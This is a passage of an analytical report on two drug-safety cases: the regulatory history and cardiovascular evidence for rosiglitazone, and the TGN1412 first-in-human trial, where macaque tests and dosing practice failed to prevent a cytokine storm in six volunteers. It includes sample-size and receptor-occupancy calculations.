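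The trials were also short. The FDA's *Medical Officer's Review of New Drug Application* (Misbin, 1999) lists placebo-controlled trials of 26 weeks and a 52-week comparison with an older drug. Even so, the FDA's outside advisers agreed unanimously in April 1999 that the benefits outweighed the risks. The agency approved rosiglitazone on 25 May, for use alone or with metformin, an older diabetes drug. It was under pressure to move quickly, according to *Rosiglitazone*, an investigation for the BMJ (Cohen, 2010). Troglitazone, a drug of the same type already on sale, could damage the liver, and doctors wanted a safer alternative.

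### Refused in Europe, then approved

The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee refused the drug on 21 October 1999. Cohen puts the vote at 14 of 25.

The committee doubted the evidence of benefit as well as the drug's safety. SmithKline Beecham had not adequately compared rosiglitazone alone with metformin. In its trial against glibenclamide, another older drug, doctors may not have used glibenclamide to best effect. The company had also tested adding rosiglitazone to older drugs, but only against adding a placebo. Doctors would normally have combined two of the older drugs, and nobody knew whether adding rosiglitazone instead was any better.

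The committee worried about weight gain, anaemia and the changes in blood fats. In trials that combined rosiglitazone with insulin, 2.5% of patients on both drugs developed heart failure, compared with 1% on insulin alone. One expert adviser questioned whether a company could sell such a drug without a long-term study of outcomes such as heart disease.

The company appealed, and the committee appointed two different members to lead the second review, according to EMA's *Background Information on the Procedure* (2004). The company ran no new trials, but it followed the existing patients for longer, which roughly doubled their total time on the drug, and added reports from American sales. It also argued that some patients had no good alternative, including those who could not tolerate metformin. In March 2000 a majority voted to approve rosiglitazone for such patients, in combination with one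 older drug, and to bar it for anyone with heart failure. Some members wanted studies of the heart risk before approval, but the majority decided that the company could do them afterwards because the approved use was so narrow.

Silvio Garattini, a committee member, told Cohen that the committee had reversed itself without new evidence. This is a slight overstatement, because longer follow-up is evidence, but the follow-up could not answer the committee's complaint about comparators. Another member said that respected diabetes specialists had urged him to approve the "wonder" drug, and that he had never experienced this before.

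Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA. What should we learn?*, find it remarkable that the FDA approved rosiglitazone as a first treatment on data similar to those European regulators had rejected. The FDA did not yet have the insulin trials, but the main disagreement was about how much a company should have to prove. The FDA accepted a fall in blood sugar as enough proof. European regulators also asked whether patients would do better than on existing drugs, then relaxed that demand for patients who had few other options.

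Neither agency was consistently stricter. In 2001 the FDA refused to approve rosiglitazone with insulin because small improvements in blood sugar did not justify the extra heart failure and other heart problems. Its reviewers asked for longer trials that measured illness and death, but the FDA approved the combination in 2003 without those trials. In 2007 the FDA advised doctors against the combination, and later that year the European agency removed its ban on it.

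### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose 0.6% of patients on other treatments have a heart attack during a trial, about the rate in the trials that Nissen and Wolski later combined. Suppose also that rosiglitazone multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 1.43, the odds ratio they estimated. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so for rare events the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk.

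The comparison group's odds are 0.006 ÷ 0.994, or 0.00604. Multiplying by 1.43 gives 0.00863, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86%. A trial therefore has to distinguish 6 heart attacks per 1,000 people from 8.6. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probabilities. The 1.96 sets the usual two-sided 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 17,300 people per group, or nearly 35,000 in all.

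A trial with 200 people in each group would record, on average, 1.2 heart attacks in the comparison group and 1.7 in the rosiglitazone group. In about half of such trials, the rosiglitazone group would have no more heart attacks than the comparison group. A reviewer could read complete and honest reports of these trials one at a time and find nothing wrong.

Pooling the trials would not have settled the question in 1999 either. Nissen and Wolski later used five trials from the original American application, which had 1,967 people on rosiglitazone and 793 on other treatments. Under the same assumptions, pooling those five would have had only about an 11% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The European committee was therefore right to want a trial designed to count heart problems, and its minority had a good reason for wanting it before approval.

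### GSK's own pooled analyses

In 2004, as more people took the drug, the World Health Organization noticed reports of heart disease among users and alerted GSK, which pooled its trials. By Cohen's account, an internal analysis in September 2005 found 29% more ischaemic events (caused by poor blood supply, such as angina and heart attacks), a difference that was not statistically significant. An updated analysis in May 2006 found 31% more.

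The FDA received a pooled analysis of 42 trials in August 2006, its commissioner told Congress the following year (*Statement of Andrew C. von Eschenbach, M.D.*, 2007). The analysis covered 8,604 patients on rosiglitazone and 5,633 on placebo or other treatments, and all but four of the trials lasted six months or less. Ischaemic events occurred in 1.99% of the rosiglitazone patients and 1.51% of the others. The hazard ratio was 1.31, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.70.

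GSK also sent a study of insurance records for 33,363 patients. It found almost identical rates of hospital treatment for heart attacks and blocked heart arteries, at 1.75 per 100 patient-years with rosiglitazone and 1.76 without. The hazard ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.10. Von Eschenbach called the two results inconsistent, but they conflict less than they seem to, because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, about 90% of the insured patients had no history of heart disease, and doctors had chosen which drug each patient took.

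FDA scientists also objected that GSK had merged patients from different trials into large groups, instead of comparing rosiglitazone with the alternative inside each trial and then combining those comparisons. Merging the patients in the trials that Nissen and Wolski pooled makes rosiglitazone look slightly safer, with heart attacks in 86 of 15,560 people on the drug (0.55%) and 72 of 12,283 on other treatments (0.59%). But one trial, ADOPT, followed patients for about four years and had twice as many people on other drugs as on rosiglitazone, which added many heart attacks to the comparison group's total. Comparing patients within each trial removes this distortion and gives the odds ratio of 1.43.

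The FDA thus had good reason to redo the calculation, but it had still not finished in June 2007. It told the public nothing about the pooled result until 21 May, nine months later. Von Eschenbach said an early warning might frighten patients into stopping treatment, which is also dangerous. Europe's regulators had received the same signal and soon updated the drug's label to reflect GSK's analysis.

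Regulators may not have had all the evidence. In 2010 *The New York Times* alleged that SmithKline Beecham had secretly compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, a rival drug of the same type, found signs that rosiglitazone posed a greater heart risk, and withheld the results from the FDA. According to a company memo it quoted, the data "should not see the light of day". GSK replied that lawyers seeking damages had disclosed documents selectively and taken them out of context.

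### Two outsiders with public summaries

The FDA spoke publicly on 21 May 2007 because the *New England Journal of Medicine* published Nissen and Wolski's analysis that day. Steven Nissen was a cardiologist who had advised the FDA on rofecoxib, and Kathy Wolski was his colleague at the Cleveland Clinic.

Nissen and Wolski could do their analysis only because of a lawsuit about another drug. New York State had accused GSK of hiding a possible suicide risk among teenagers taking its antidepressant paroxetine. In a 2004 settlement, the company agreed to put summaries of its trials on a public website. Nissen and Wolski took 35 of their 42 trials from that site, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. They added five trials from FDA documents and two large published ones.

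The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds ratio for cardiovascular deaths was 1.64 (confidence interval 0.98 to 2.74), with 39 deaths on rosiglitazone and 22 on other treatments.

Nissen and Wolski had no patient records, so they could not tell when a heart attack happened, or whether the same person both had a heart attack and died of cardiovascular causes. They called for GSK to give its data to an independent academic centre. GSK and the FDA, which had better information, already had a similar estimate. Publication mainly changed how people responded to it. Rosiglitazone sales halved, and in July an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this type of drug. The panel also voted to keep it on the market.

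### Trials with no heart attacks

Critics objected most to how Nissen and Wolski treated trials with no events. If no one in either group has a heart attack, the odds ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Nissen and Wolski left out six trials that had recorded neither a heart attack nor a cardiovascular death.

Friedrich and colleagues (2009), in another paper called *Rosiglitazone*, found more such trials on GSK's website, for a total of 54. Sixteen of these, with 4,241 patients, had no heart attacks. To include them, the researchers used the risk difference, which subtracts one group's rate from the other's, so it has a value even when both are zero. The increase in heart attacks was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

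Whether to include those trials depends on the question. They help in estimating the absolute risk, because they show that heart attacks were rare among such patients, but they provide very little evidence about whether the drug multiplies that risk. The change in the result is also smaller than it sounds, because a p-value of 0.06 is hardly different from one of 0.03.

Another way to include an empty trial is to add a small number, usually 0.5, to every cell of its table. This can create a false result when the groups differ in size. Suppose a trial has 200 people on rosiglitazone and 100 on placebo, and nobody has a heart attack. After the correction, the odds are 0.5 ÷ 200.5 on the drug and 0.5 ÷ 100.5 on placebo, so the odds ratio is about 0.5. The drug appears to halve the risk only because more people took it. Many rosiglitazone trials had unequal groups. Another correction scales the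 added numbers to the size of each group, which gives an odds ratio of 1 in this example. Wallach and colleagues tried both methods and generally estimated greater harm with the scaled version.

Nissen and Wolski themselves were concerned about other weaknesses. Only one of the 42 trials described any adjudication of heart attacks, and with 158 heart attacks in total, reclassifying a few could have changed the conclusion. Uneven dropout was another problem. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* reports that in 66% of 54 trials, drawn from a set the FDA received in 2010, a larger share of the comparison group left early. Shorter follow-up means fewer heart attacks are counted in that group, which could make rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

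GlaxoSmithKline argued in *Cardiovascular Safety of Rosiglitazone* (2007) that the evidence overall showed no consistent increase in heart attacks, and it later cited a pooled analysis of 164 trials that found no association. But an analysis of four trials with 14,291 people, which did not depend on tiny studies, gave a relative risk of 1.42. The pooled analyses reviewed in *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* all pointed towards harm, although not all the results were statistically significant. That makes some increase in risk more likely than not, but these analyses reused many of the same patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

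### RECORD

RECORD, the trial that European regulators had requested in 2000, was supposed to settle whether rosiglitazone raised cardiovascular risk. It enrolled about 4,450 people who were already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea (the class of drug that includes glibenclamide). Investigators randomly assigned them to add either rosiglitazone or whichever of the two older drugs they weren't already taking. The endpoint was cardiovascular death or hospital admission for a cardiovascular cause.

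After an average of five and a half years, 321 of 2,220 people on rosiglitazone and 323 of 2,227 on the older drugs had reached the endpoint. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16. In 2009, the European agency accepted this as showing no difference.

However, RECORD was an open-label trial, so patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. Experts who did not know the treatment adjudicated the events, but they could judge only the cases sent to them. A doctor who knew that a patient was on rosiglitazone might decide differently about admitting the patient to hospital or reporting chest pain. The endpoint was also so broad that hundreds of admissions for other reasons could hide a modest increase in heart attacks. Cohen reports that Senate investigators cited a GSK slide show that said RECORD would not provide enough data to test cardiovascular safety.

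The FDA had not reviewed the trial's design beforehand. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer who examined the trial in 2009 and 2010, wrote that the agency would have judged the design unacceptable. He also read individual case forms, which the European agency had not done. The forms were so long that he could read only 549 of them; one patient's file ran to 1,438 pages. He found 70 serious problems, and those that favoured rosiglitazone outnumbered the others by four to one. In eight cases, all involving patients on rosiglitazone, nobody had referred a possible event for adjudication.

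Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have raised its relative risk to 1.4 and made the increase statistically significant. But his sample cannot show that those heart attacks occurred, because only 100 of the forms were chosen at random and the rest came from cases whose adjudication was already in dispute. GSK pointed out that an FDA inspection had found no pervasive faults in the trial.

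The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to independently re-adjudicate RECORD, and the institute confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. This is good evidence that biased judging did not produce the trial's result, but weaker evidence that the open-label design did not, because a later panel cannot judge events that doctors never recorded.

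### Restrictions, and their removal

In March 2010 the European Medicines Agency renewed rosiglitazone's authorisation and called its benefit-risk balance favourable (EMA, *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after authorisation*, 2010). On 23 September it suspended the drug. The same day, the FDA kept it on sale but required patients and doctors to sign consent forms (Associated Press, 2010). American patients could soon get it only from specialist mail-order pharmacies.

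New studies had appeared in those six months, including a comparison with pioglitazone by David Graham, the FDA scientist who had studied rofecoxib. Pouwels and van Grootheest doubt that these studies made the risk much clearer than it had been in 2007. They think regulators could put off a hard decision while RECORD was running. By late 2010, RECORD was over and the FDA had halted another trial, TIDE, so regulators had no more trial results to wait for. Pioglitazone also looked safer in observational studies, so most patients could manage without rosiglitazone.

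The FDA's staff had been divided since 2007. Its drug safety office had recommended withdrawing the drug that year, arguing that the possible harm was serious enough to outweigh the uncertainty. The office that approves new drugs wanted stronger warnings and a proper trial, and it prevailed. Graham had criticised the same division of power in the rofecoxib case.

The agency lifted the restrictions in 2013, after the re-examination of RECORD. By then few doctors wanted to prescribe the drug. Wallach and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was still available in the United States but no longer in most other countries.

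### What the patient records showed

GSK eventually let outside researchers apply for its patient-level data. Wallach and colleagues obtained usable records on 21,156 patients from 33 trials and combined them with summaries of 103 other trials.

| Outcome | Data | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 33 trials with patient records | 1.54 | 1.14 to 2.09 |
| Heart attack | 33 trials with patient records | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
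| Heart attack | All 136 trials | 1.08 | 0.89 to 1.31 |
| Heart attack, heart failure or death | 33 trials with patient records | 1.33 | 1.09 to 1.61 |
| Heart attack, heart failure or death | The same 33 trials plus RECORD | 1.17 | 1.03 to 1.33 |

The estimate for heart attacks depended on which data the researchers used. They could check GSK's earlier summaries against the patient records for 29 trials, and the records contained more heart attacks in 26 of them. Counting the additional heart attacks made little difference to the odds ratio in the trials with both kinds of data, because the summaries had omitted heart attacks in both the rosiglitazone and control groups. The estimate fell when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries.

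In those trials, about 0.35% of patients had a heart attack, compared with about 1.3% in the trials with full records, although the two groups of trials were typically of similar length. The patients may have been healthier, but GSK's summaries had missed many heart attacks elsewhere, so poor reporting probably explains some of the difference. RECORD also had a large influence, because it contributed more events to the combined outcome than the other 33 trials together.

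The increase in heart failure with rosiglitazone is well established. It appeared in the insulin trials before European approval, in RECORD's interim results (hazard ratio 2.15), and in the patient records. GSK accepted that the drug's fluid retention could cause or worsen heart failure. The size of any increase in heart attacks is still disputed, and the data are compatible with no increase. If 0.6% of patients would have a heart attack without the drug, an odds ratio of 1.08 means about 480 extra heart attacks per million users, and 1.43 means about 2,600.

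### The FDA's 2008 rule

In guidance issued in 2008, the FDA began requiring companies to compare cardiovascular events on a new diabetes drug with those on a placebo or another treatment, and to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio. The upper bound had to be below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 in studies after approval.

The rule gave companies a reason to look for harm. Previously, a company with a few small trials could truthfully say that it had found no significant increase in heart attacks. Under the rule, the same trials would fail, because so few events produce a very wide interval. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a company needs about 90 events for an 80% chance of getting the top of the interval below 1.8, and about 455 for the same chance of getting it below 1.3. Nissen and Wolski had 158 heart attacks from 42 trials, and the top of their interval was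 1.98. In GSK's 2006 analysis the top was 1.70, which would have met the 1.8 limit for approval but not the later limit of 1.3.

The confidence interval for RECORD's broad endpoint had an upper bound of 1.16, well below both limits. The rule could not protect against a badly designed trial, and missed events in both groups can make a harmful drug look more like its comparator. Pouwels and van Grootheest recommended that regulators examine the protocols of safety trials before the trials start, which the FDA had not done for RECORD.

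Companies then ran large trials designed to show that their diabetes drugs did not cause heart attacks and strokes. These trials found two effects on heart failure that measuring HbA1c would not have revealed. SAVOR-TIMI 53, published in 2013, found more hospital admissions for heart failure among people taking the diabetes drug saxagliptin. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* recounts that in 2015 another trial found that an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, had a beneficial effect on heart failure. The benefit was unexpected, and manufacturers then tested such drugs as treatments for heart failure.

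In March 2020 the FDA issued draft guidance to replace the 2008 rule. The draft dropped the fixed limits of 1.8 and 1.3 and called for more patients and longer treatment before approval, including people who already had heart disease or kidney disease. These changes address a weakness in rosiglitazone's approval, which relied on short trials in healthier patients. But without a fixed limit, companies no longer automatically have to collect the hundreds of events needed to rule out a moderate increase in heart attacks.

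## TGN1412 and the animal test that misled

When the MHRA considered TGN1412 in January 2006, it had no human data, whereas the regulators who argued over rofecoxib and rosiglitazone had results from thousands of patients. TeGenero, a small German company, was developing the antibody to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a form of leukaemia, and wanted to test it first in healthy men. Its case for safety relied heavily on macaques, which had stayed well on a dose 500 times higher than the one it proposed for the trial. On 13 March, six men received the proposed dose, and all six needed intensive care.

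### The morning of 13 March

Parexel, which runs trials for drug developers, conducted the study in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men at the hospital, describe what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Six men received TGN1412 and two received a saline placebo. Staff started at 8 a.m. and dosed one man every ten minutes. The TGN1412 dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or about 7 to 9 milligrams per man, and each infusion took three to six minutes.

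Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions, and by 95 minutes all six men on the drug had back pain. Nausea, diarrhoea and high fever followed. After about four hours their blood pressure fell, and after five hours one man showed signs of respiratory failure. The men were having a cytokine storm. Cytokines are proteins that immune cells release to signal to other cells, and in a storm there are so many that the inflammation damages the body's own organs. The median level of one cytokine, TNF-alpha, rose from about 3 picograms per millilitre before the infusion to 1,760 an hour later. The trial staff did not have the men's blood results while the reaction developed, because under the protocol the samples went to an outside laboratory.

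Twelve hours after his infusion, one man went to intensive care on a ventilator. Hospital staff moved the other five there at about 16 hours because they feared that the men would deteriorate as quickly. All six had damaged lungs and failing kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days. Everyone survived, but the sickest man had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. In the following month, five of the six had trouble concentrating and finding words. *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody design, reports that some of the injuries were permanent.

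The Royal Statistical Society's published timetable of the doses shows how little the ten-minute gaps protected the men. The first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Since no headache began less than 50 minutes after an infusion, nobody could have felt ill before 8:50, when the fifth man's dose was due. Matching the two accounts by dose shows that the two men who became most seriously ill received the drug at 8:30 and 8:40. If Parexel had waited two hours after the first man, his symptoms would have given it reason to stop before anyone else received the drug.

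### Why macaques seemed a suitable test

T cells, which direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals before they act, as *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains. One comes through the T-cell receptor when the cell meets the particular foreign substance it recognises, and the other comes through a second receptor, CD28. Needing both signals limits the response to the few T cells that recognise the threat. TGN1412, which immunologists call a superagonist, binds to CD28 in a way that activates the cell without the first signal, so it can activate whole populations of T cells at once.

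TeGenero expected the drug to calm the immune system. In rodents, antibodies of this kind mainly expanded regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. Peter Lachmann, the immunologist who wrote a chapter of the Royal Statistical Society's report, found this surprising, because nearly all T cells in the broader class that includes regulatory cells carry CD28. The scientists who developed the antibody had suggested that it first activates ordinary T cells, which release a cytokine that regulatory cells respond to strongly, and that the regulatory cells then bring the ordinary ones under control. Lachmann thought that this explanation, if right, should have been a reason for caution, because the outcome would depend on the balance between the two kinds of cell, which could differ between species or even between people.

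The company chose macaques because their CD28 receptor closely resembles the human one. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later compared the CD28 genes of 25 monkeys with the human sequence. The part of the receptor outside the cell was identical, and TGN1412 bound to human and monkey T cells to a similar extent.

Shortly before TeGenero applied, the Academy of Medical Sciences published a report to which several MHRA staff had contributed in a personal capacity. It warned that most antibodies of this type have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. But TGN1412 temporarily raised T-cell numbers in macaques, and the animals showed no signs of illness even at 50 milligrams per kilogram. A reviewer could reasonably have thought TGN1412 was one of the exceptions.

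In the monkeys, two cytokines, IL-5 and IL-6, rose about 9-fold at 5 milligrams per kilogram and 18-fold at 50. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, argues that this should have prompted more caution. However, TNF-alpha and interferon gamma, which rose dramatically in the volunteers, did not rise in the monkeys. The IL-5 and IL-6 increases were a reason to measure cytokines carefully in the first person dosed, but they did not by themselves predict a cytokine storm.

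### What nobody knew about the monkeys

The MHRA asked the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), a British laboratory that tests biological medicines, to help find out what had gone wrong. Its scientists eventually identified a difference between humans and macaques that meant monkey studies would never have predicted the reaction. The finding, published in 2010, was that effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and can respond quickly, carry CD28 in humans but not in macaques. These cells caused the storm, and nobody knew of the difference in 2006, according to a review of animal models, *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*.

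A larger animal study would not have helped, because macaque cells could not produce the reaction. If 16 macaques stay well, the true rate of harm in macaques could still be as high as 17%. Testing 1,000 would have narrowed that estimate without revealing anything about the reaction. Proxy tasks in AI testing, which stand in for dangerous ones, can fail for a similar reason.

Standard laboratory tests on human cells had also been falsely reassuring, because TGN1412 did not provoke inflammation in them. In *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007), Richard Stebbings and his colleagues at NIBSC reported that when they fixed the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it loose in the liquid, human white blood cells multiplied and released large amounts of cytokines. The results also suggested that the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates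 the immune system most.

Fixing the antibody may reproduce what happens in the body, where neighbouring cells can hold an antibody by its stem while its arms bind to the T cell. Stebbings (2015) states in *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster cytokine storm correlated with IL-2 release* that these tests would have predicted the reaction. That is probably true, but NIBSC developed the tests after the trial, so the MHRA could not have asked for the results.

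It could have asked whether the antibody's stem mattered. OKT3, an older antibody that activates T cells, was known to cause cytokine storms. Researchers had shown that it stimulated T cells only if its stem could bind to other cells, and that versions engineered not to bind suppressed the immune system instead. Lachmann wrote that testing fragments of TGN1412 for the same effect would not have been difficult. An immunologist who knew the OKT3 work had a reason to request that experiment, though whether it would have revealed the danger depended on the laboratory's setup.

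### Two ways to calculate the dose

TeGenero started from the monkeys' no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 50 milligrams per kilogram. The usual conversion from macaques to people, based on body surface area, divides that dose by about 3.1, and the standard safety factor divides it by another 10. The company set its starting dose for people well below the result.

The alternative is to ask how many human receptors a dose would occupy. The fraction depends on the drug's concentration, *C*, and its binding constant, *K*, which is the concentration that fills half the receptors:

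fraction occupied = *C* ÷ (*C* + *K*)

Suppose the drug spreads through 2.5 litres of blood plasma in a 70-kilogram man, its binding constant is 1.9 nanomolar, and its molar mass is 150,000 grams per mole, as is usual for antibodies of this type.

| Step | From the monkeys' NOAEL | From binding to human CD28 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 mg/kg caused no illness | 0.1 mg/kg × 70 kg = 7 mg |
| Convert | 50 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 16 mg/kg in people | 7 mg ÷ 2.5 litres = 2.8 mg per litre |
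| Adjust | 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 mg/kg | 2.8 mg per litre ≈ 19 nanomolar |
| Result | Reduced again to 0.1 mg/kg, 1/500 of the NOAEL | 19 ÷ (19 + 1.9) ≈ 91% of receptors occupied |

The same dose therefore looks tiny by one method and nearly the maximum by the other. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports that the government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, calculated an occupancy of 86.2% to 90.9%. The paper's own laboratory measurements gave about 45% to 80%. Even the low end is high for a first dose of a drug that switches cells on. The conclusion doesn't depend on an exact binding constant, because TGN1412 would still occupy about half the receptors if it bound ten times more weakly than assumed here.

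TeGenero planned to increase the dose in three further steps to 5 milligrams per kilogram. By this formula, that fiftyfold increase would have raised occupancy only from 91% to 99.8%, so a trial that was supposed to approach the drug's full effect gradually started close to it.

High receptor occupancy does not prove that a drug is dangerous. Some drugs must block most of their target receptors to work. The macaques stayed well with at least as much of their CD28 occupied as the volunteers had. But the calculation shows that the apparent 500-fold safety margin depended entirely on monkeys and people responding alike, and that the low dose offered little protection if they did not.

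Lachmann could not find measurements of how strongly TGN1412 bound to human and monkey CD28 in the documents the MHRA had released. He wrote that such measurements are easy to make and should be available whenever a company calculates a human dose from animals. *TGN1412* reports that researchers had measured the antibody's binding before the trial. An MHRA reviewer may therefore have had to ask TeGenero for the number. After that, the calculation needed only the man's weight, his plasma volume and one line of arithmetic.

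Reviewers had good reason to ask, since they knew the drug was designed to activate human T cells in an unprecedented way. However, the method was not yet routine for choosing first doses. The useful warning came from calculating human occupancy alone, and comparing binding strength between species could have misled reviewers. Lachmann wanted to use binding strength to adjust the monkey dose for people, but TGN1412 binds similarly in both species, so the adjustment would have changed little and might have increased confidence in the monkey results. He himself doubted that it could explain why people reacted to 0.1 milligrams per kilogram when monkeys tolerated 50.

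### What the reviewers asked

TeGenero made a valid application on 23 December 2005, and the MHRA's assessors wrote reports dated 6, 23 and 24 January. The toxicology assessor recognised how new the drug was and noticed that TGN1412 had much less effect in rhesus monkeys than a closely related antibody. The assessor suggested that the two antibodies might differ in how they bound to CD28 or in how their stems bound to other cells. The Royal Statistical Society called this prescient. But the comparison involved only three monkeys, and it did not lead the MHRA to stop the trial.

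The medical assessor judged the balance of risk and benefit for healthy volunteers "favourable". According to the Society, the assessor did not query the use of healthy volunteers, the lack of an interval between doses, or the delay before blood results would arrive. TeGenero had raised the possibility of a cytokine storm in its brochure, by analogy with OKT3, and said that doctors must take appropriate countermeasures. It did not specify the countermeasures, and the assessor did not ask what they were.

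The local ethics committee asked for a clinical immunologist's view of the animal data. It received three responses, only one of which directly addressed the trial's design. That response was on TeGenero's notepaper and called the risk of a cytokine reaction low but impossible to exclude completely. The committee also questioned the £2,000 payment to each volunteer and asked for a simpler information sheet for them. The revised sheet dropped the term "cytokine release", the name of the reaction the experts were discussing.

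These failures were partly due to routine. The model applications that European regulators provided for sponsors did not specify an interval between dosing volunteers, so TeGenero's protocol looked adequate by that standard. The Society later obtained the designs of other first-in-human trials through a freedom of information request. In the controlled trials in healthy volunteers, the median first group had eight people, six of them on the drug, as at Northwick Park. A reviewer used to seeing that design had little reason to question it unless the drug itself gave them one.

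### Unforeseen or unforeseeable

The MHRA published interim findings on 5 April 2006 and a final report in May. The agency found no contamination or manufacturing fault and said that Parexel had followed the protocol, according to BioCentury's *MHRA issues report on TeGenero trial*. It blamed an unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans. A critic named Shamoo told The Scientist, in *UK drug trial effects were unpredicted*, that the MHRA was bound to justify its own decision to approve the trial. *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy* recounts that the medical journal BMJ and others had called for an inquiry independent of the agency.

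The MHRA was right about manufacturing and the protocol. Its account of the biology is also fair if it means that nobody could have predicted the cytokine storm from the monkey tests. But this type of reaction was foreseeable, because the brochure had named it. TeGenero and the reviewers had considered it and thought it unlikely. They could have protected the volunteers in case that judgment was wrong, even without knowing about macaque memory cells.

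The Duff group issued an interim report in July 2006 and a final report that December, with 22 recommendations. *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that the group concluded the storm was an "on target" effect, meaning that the drug caused it by acting on CD28 as designed. The group also warned of an "inherent hazard" in relying on animal tests for drugs made for a human target. Its final report called for regulators to have access to independent experts and for companies to choose doses conservatively, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). The group examined the scientific questions raised by the trial but not how Parexel and TeGenero had run it, which disappointed some critics.

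The Royal Statistical Society was harsher about the evidence. It objected that TeGenero's brochure repeatedly treated the lack of a visible effect in a small experiment as a reason to proceed, and often gave results without any measure of how much they varied. The Society believed that proper statistical analysis would have reduced confidence in the starting dose. That seems likely, but statistics alone could not have revealed the missing CD28, and would have helped only if the analyst had also allowed for serious doubt about whether monkeys were a good guide to people.

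### One person at a time

Both groups criticised how Parexel had dosed the volunteers. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the Duff group recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and allowing time for a reaction before treating anyone else. The Society called simultaneous treatment "inappropriate" in a genuine first-in-human trial and could find no compelling reason for it except speed, cost, convenience and slightly more uniform measurements of drug levels.

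The Society used two imaginary researchers, Smith and Jones, to explain how uncertainty adds up. Jones is sure that a drug has a 0.9% chance of harming each person. Smith is 99% confident that the chance is only 0.1%, but has a 1% suspicion that it is 80%. For the first volunteer, they give the same risk:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009

If the first volunteer falls ill, Jones still puts the second volunteer's risk at 0.9%. Smith now thinks there is an 89% chance that the drug is the dangerous kind, and puts the second volunteer's risk at about 71%.

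Waiting is therefore much more valuable to Smith. If six people take the drug together, both researchers expect an average of 0.054 people to be harmed. If staff instead dose one person at a time and stop at the first serious reaction, Smith expects 0.016, about 70% fewer, while Jones still expects 0.053. TGN1412 was like Smith's drug, because reviewers thought a cytokine storm unlikely, but if they were wrong, it was likely to affect everyone.

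Waiting between doses does not protect the first person, and it protects the others only if the reaction appears before the next dose. Here the reaction appeared within two hours. The Society wanted sponsors to justify the interval using what they knew about how quickly the drug would act, and to state how long blood results would take. It added that trials with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm should take place only in hospitals equipped to treat one.

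### Reactions that other companies had seen

The Duff group also worried that a company might unknowingly repeat another company's accident. It called for information on unpublished trials and their adverse reactions, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial catastrophe lends impetus reform*. Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* adds that the group wanted companies to share results more freely, even from unsuccessful trials. A sponsor has little commercial reason to publish a failed first trial, but the trial's results may be the best available human evidence about the next drug with a similar target.

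Regulators receive files from many companies, so they are well placed to notice such a pattern, but the MHRA was not equipped to do so. It initially refused the Royal Statistical Society's request for data on first-in-human trials because of the cost. Its database of trial designs shared no identifiers with its database of serious reactions, and until June 2006 it did not mark which trials were the first in people. After an appeal, an official extracted the data. Of 32 first-in-human trials of biological drugs approved since May 2004, two had reported suspected serious reactions, the TGN1412 trial and one in patients with cystic fibrosis.

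Without these data, the general safety record of early trials was falsely reassuring. An industry body had counted 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers in the 1990s, or about 0.2%. But most early trials tested ordinary chemical drugs. The MHRA authorised 842 early trials of chemical drugs in healthy volunteers in the roughly 20 months to May 2006, and only 66 of biological drugs. Even a complete record of those 66 would have been weak evidence about the first drug of a new type.

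### The new rules, and the drug's return

The MHRA acted before the Duff group reported. From May 2006, it required additional expert advice before authorising a first trial of any antibody of this type, or of any drug that acted on the immune system in a new way. It also identified six such trials that had not started, and the sponsors agreed to suspend the trials or their applications.

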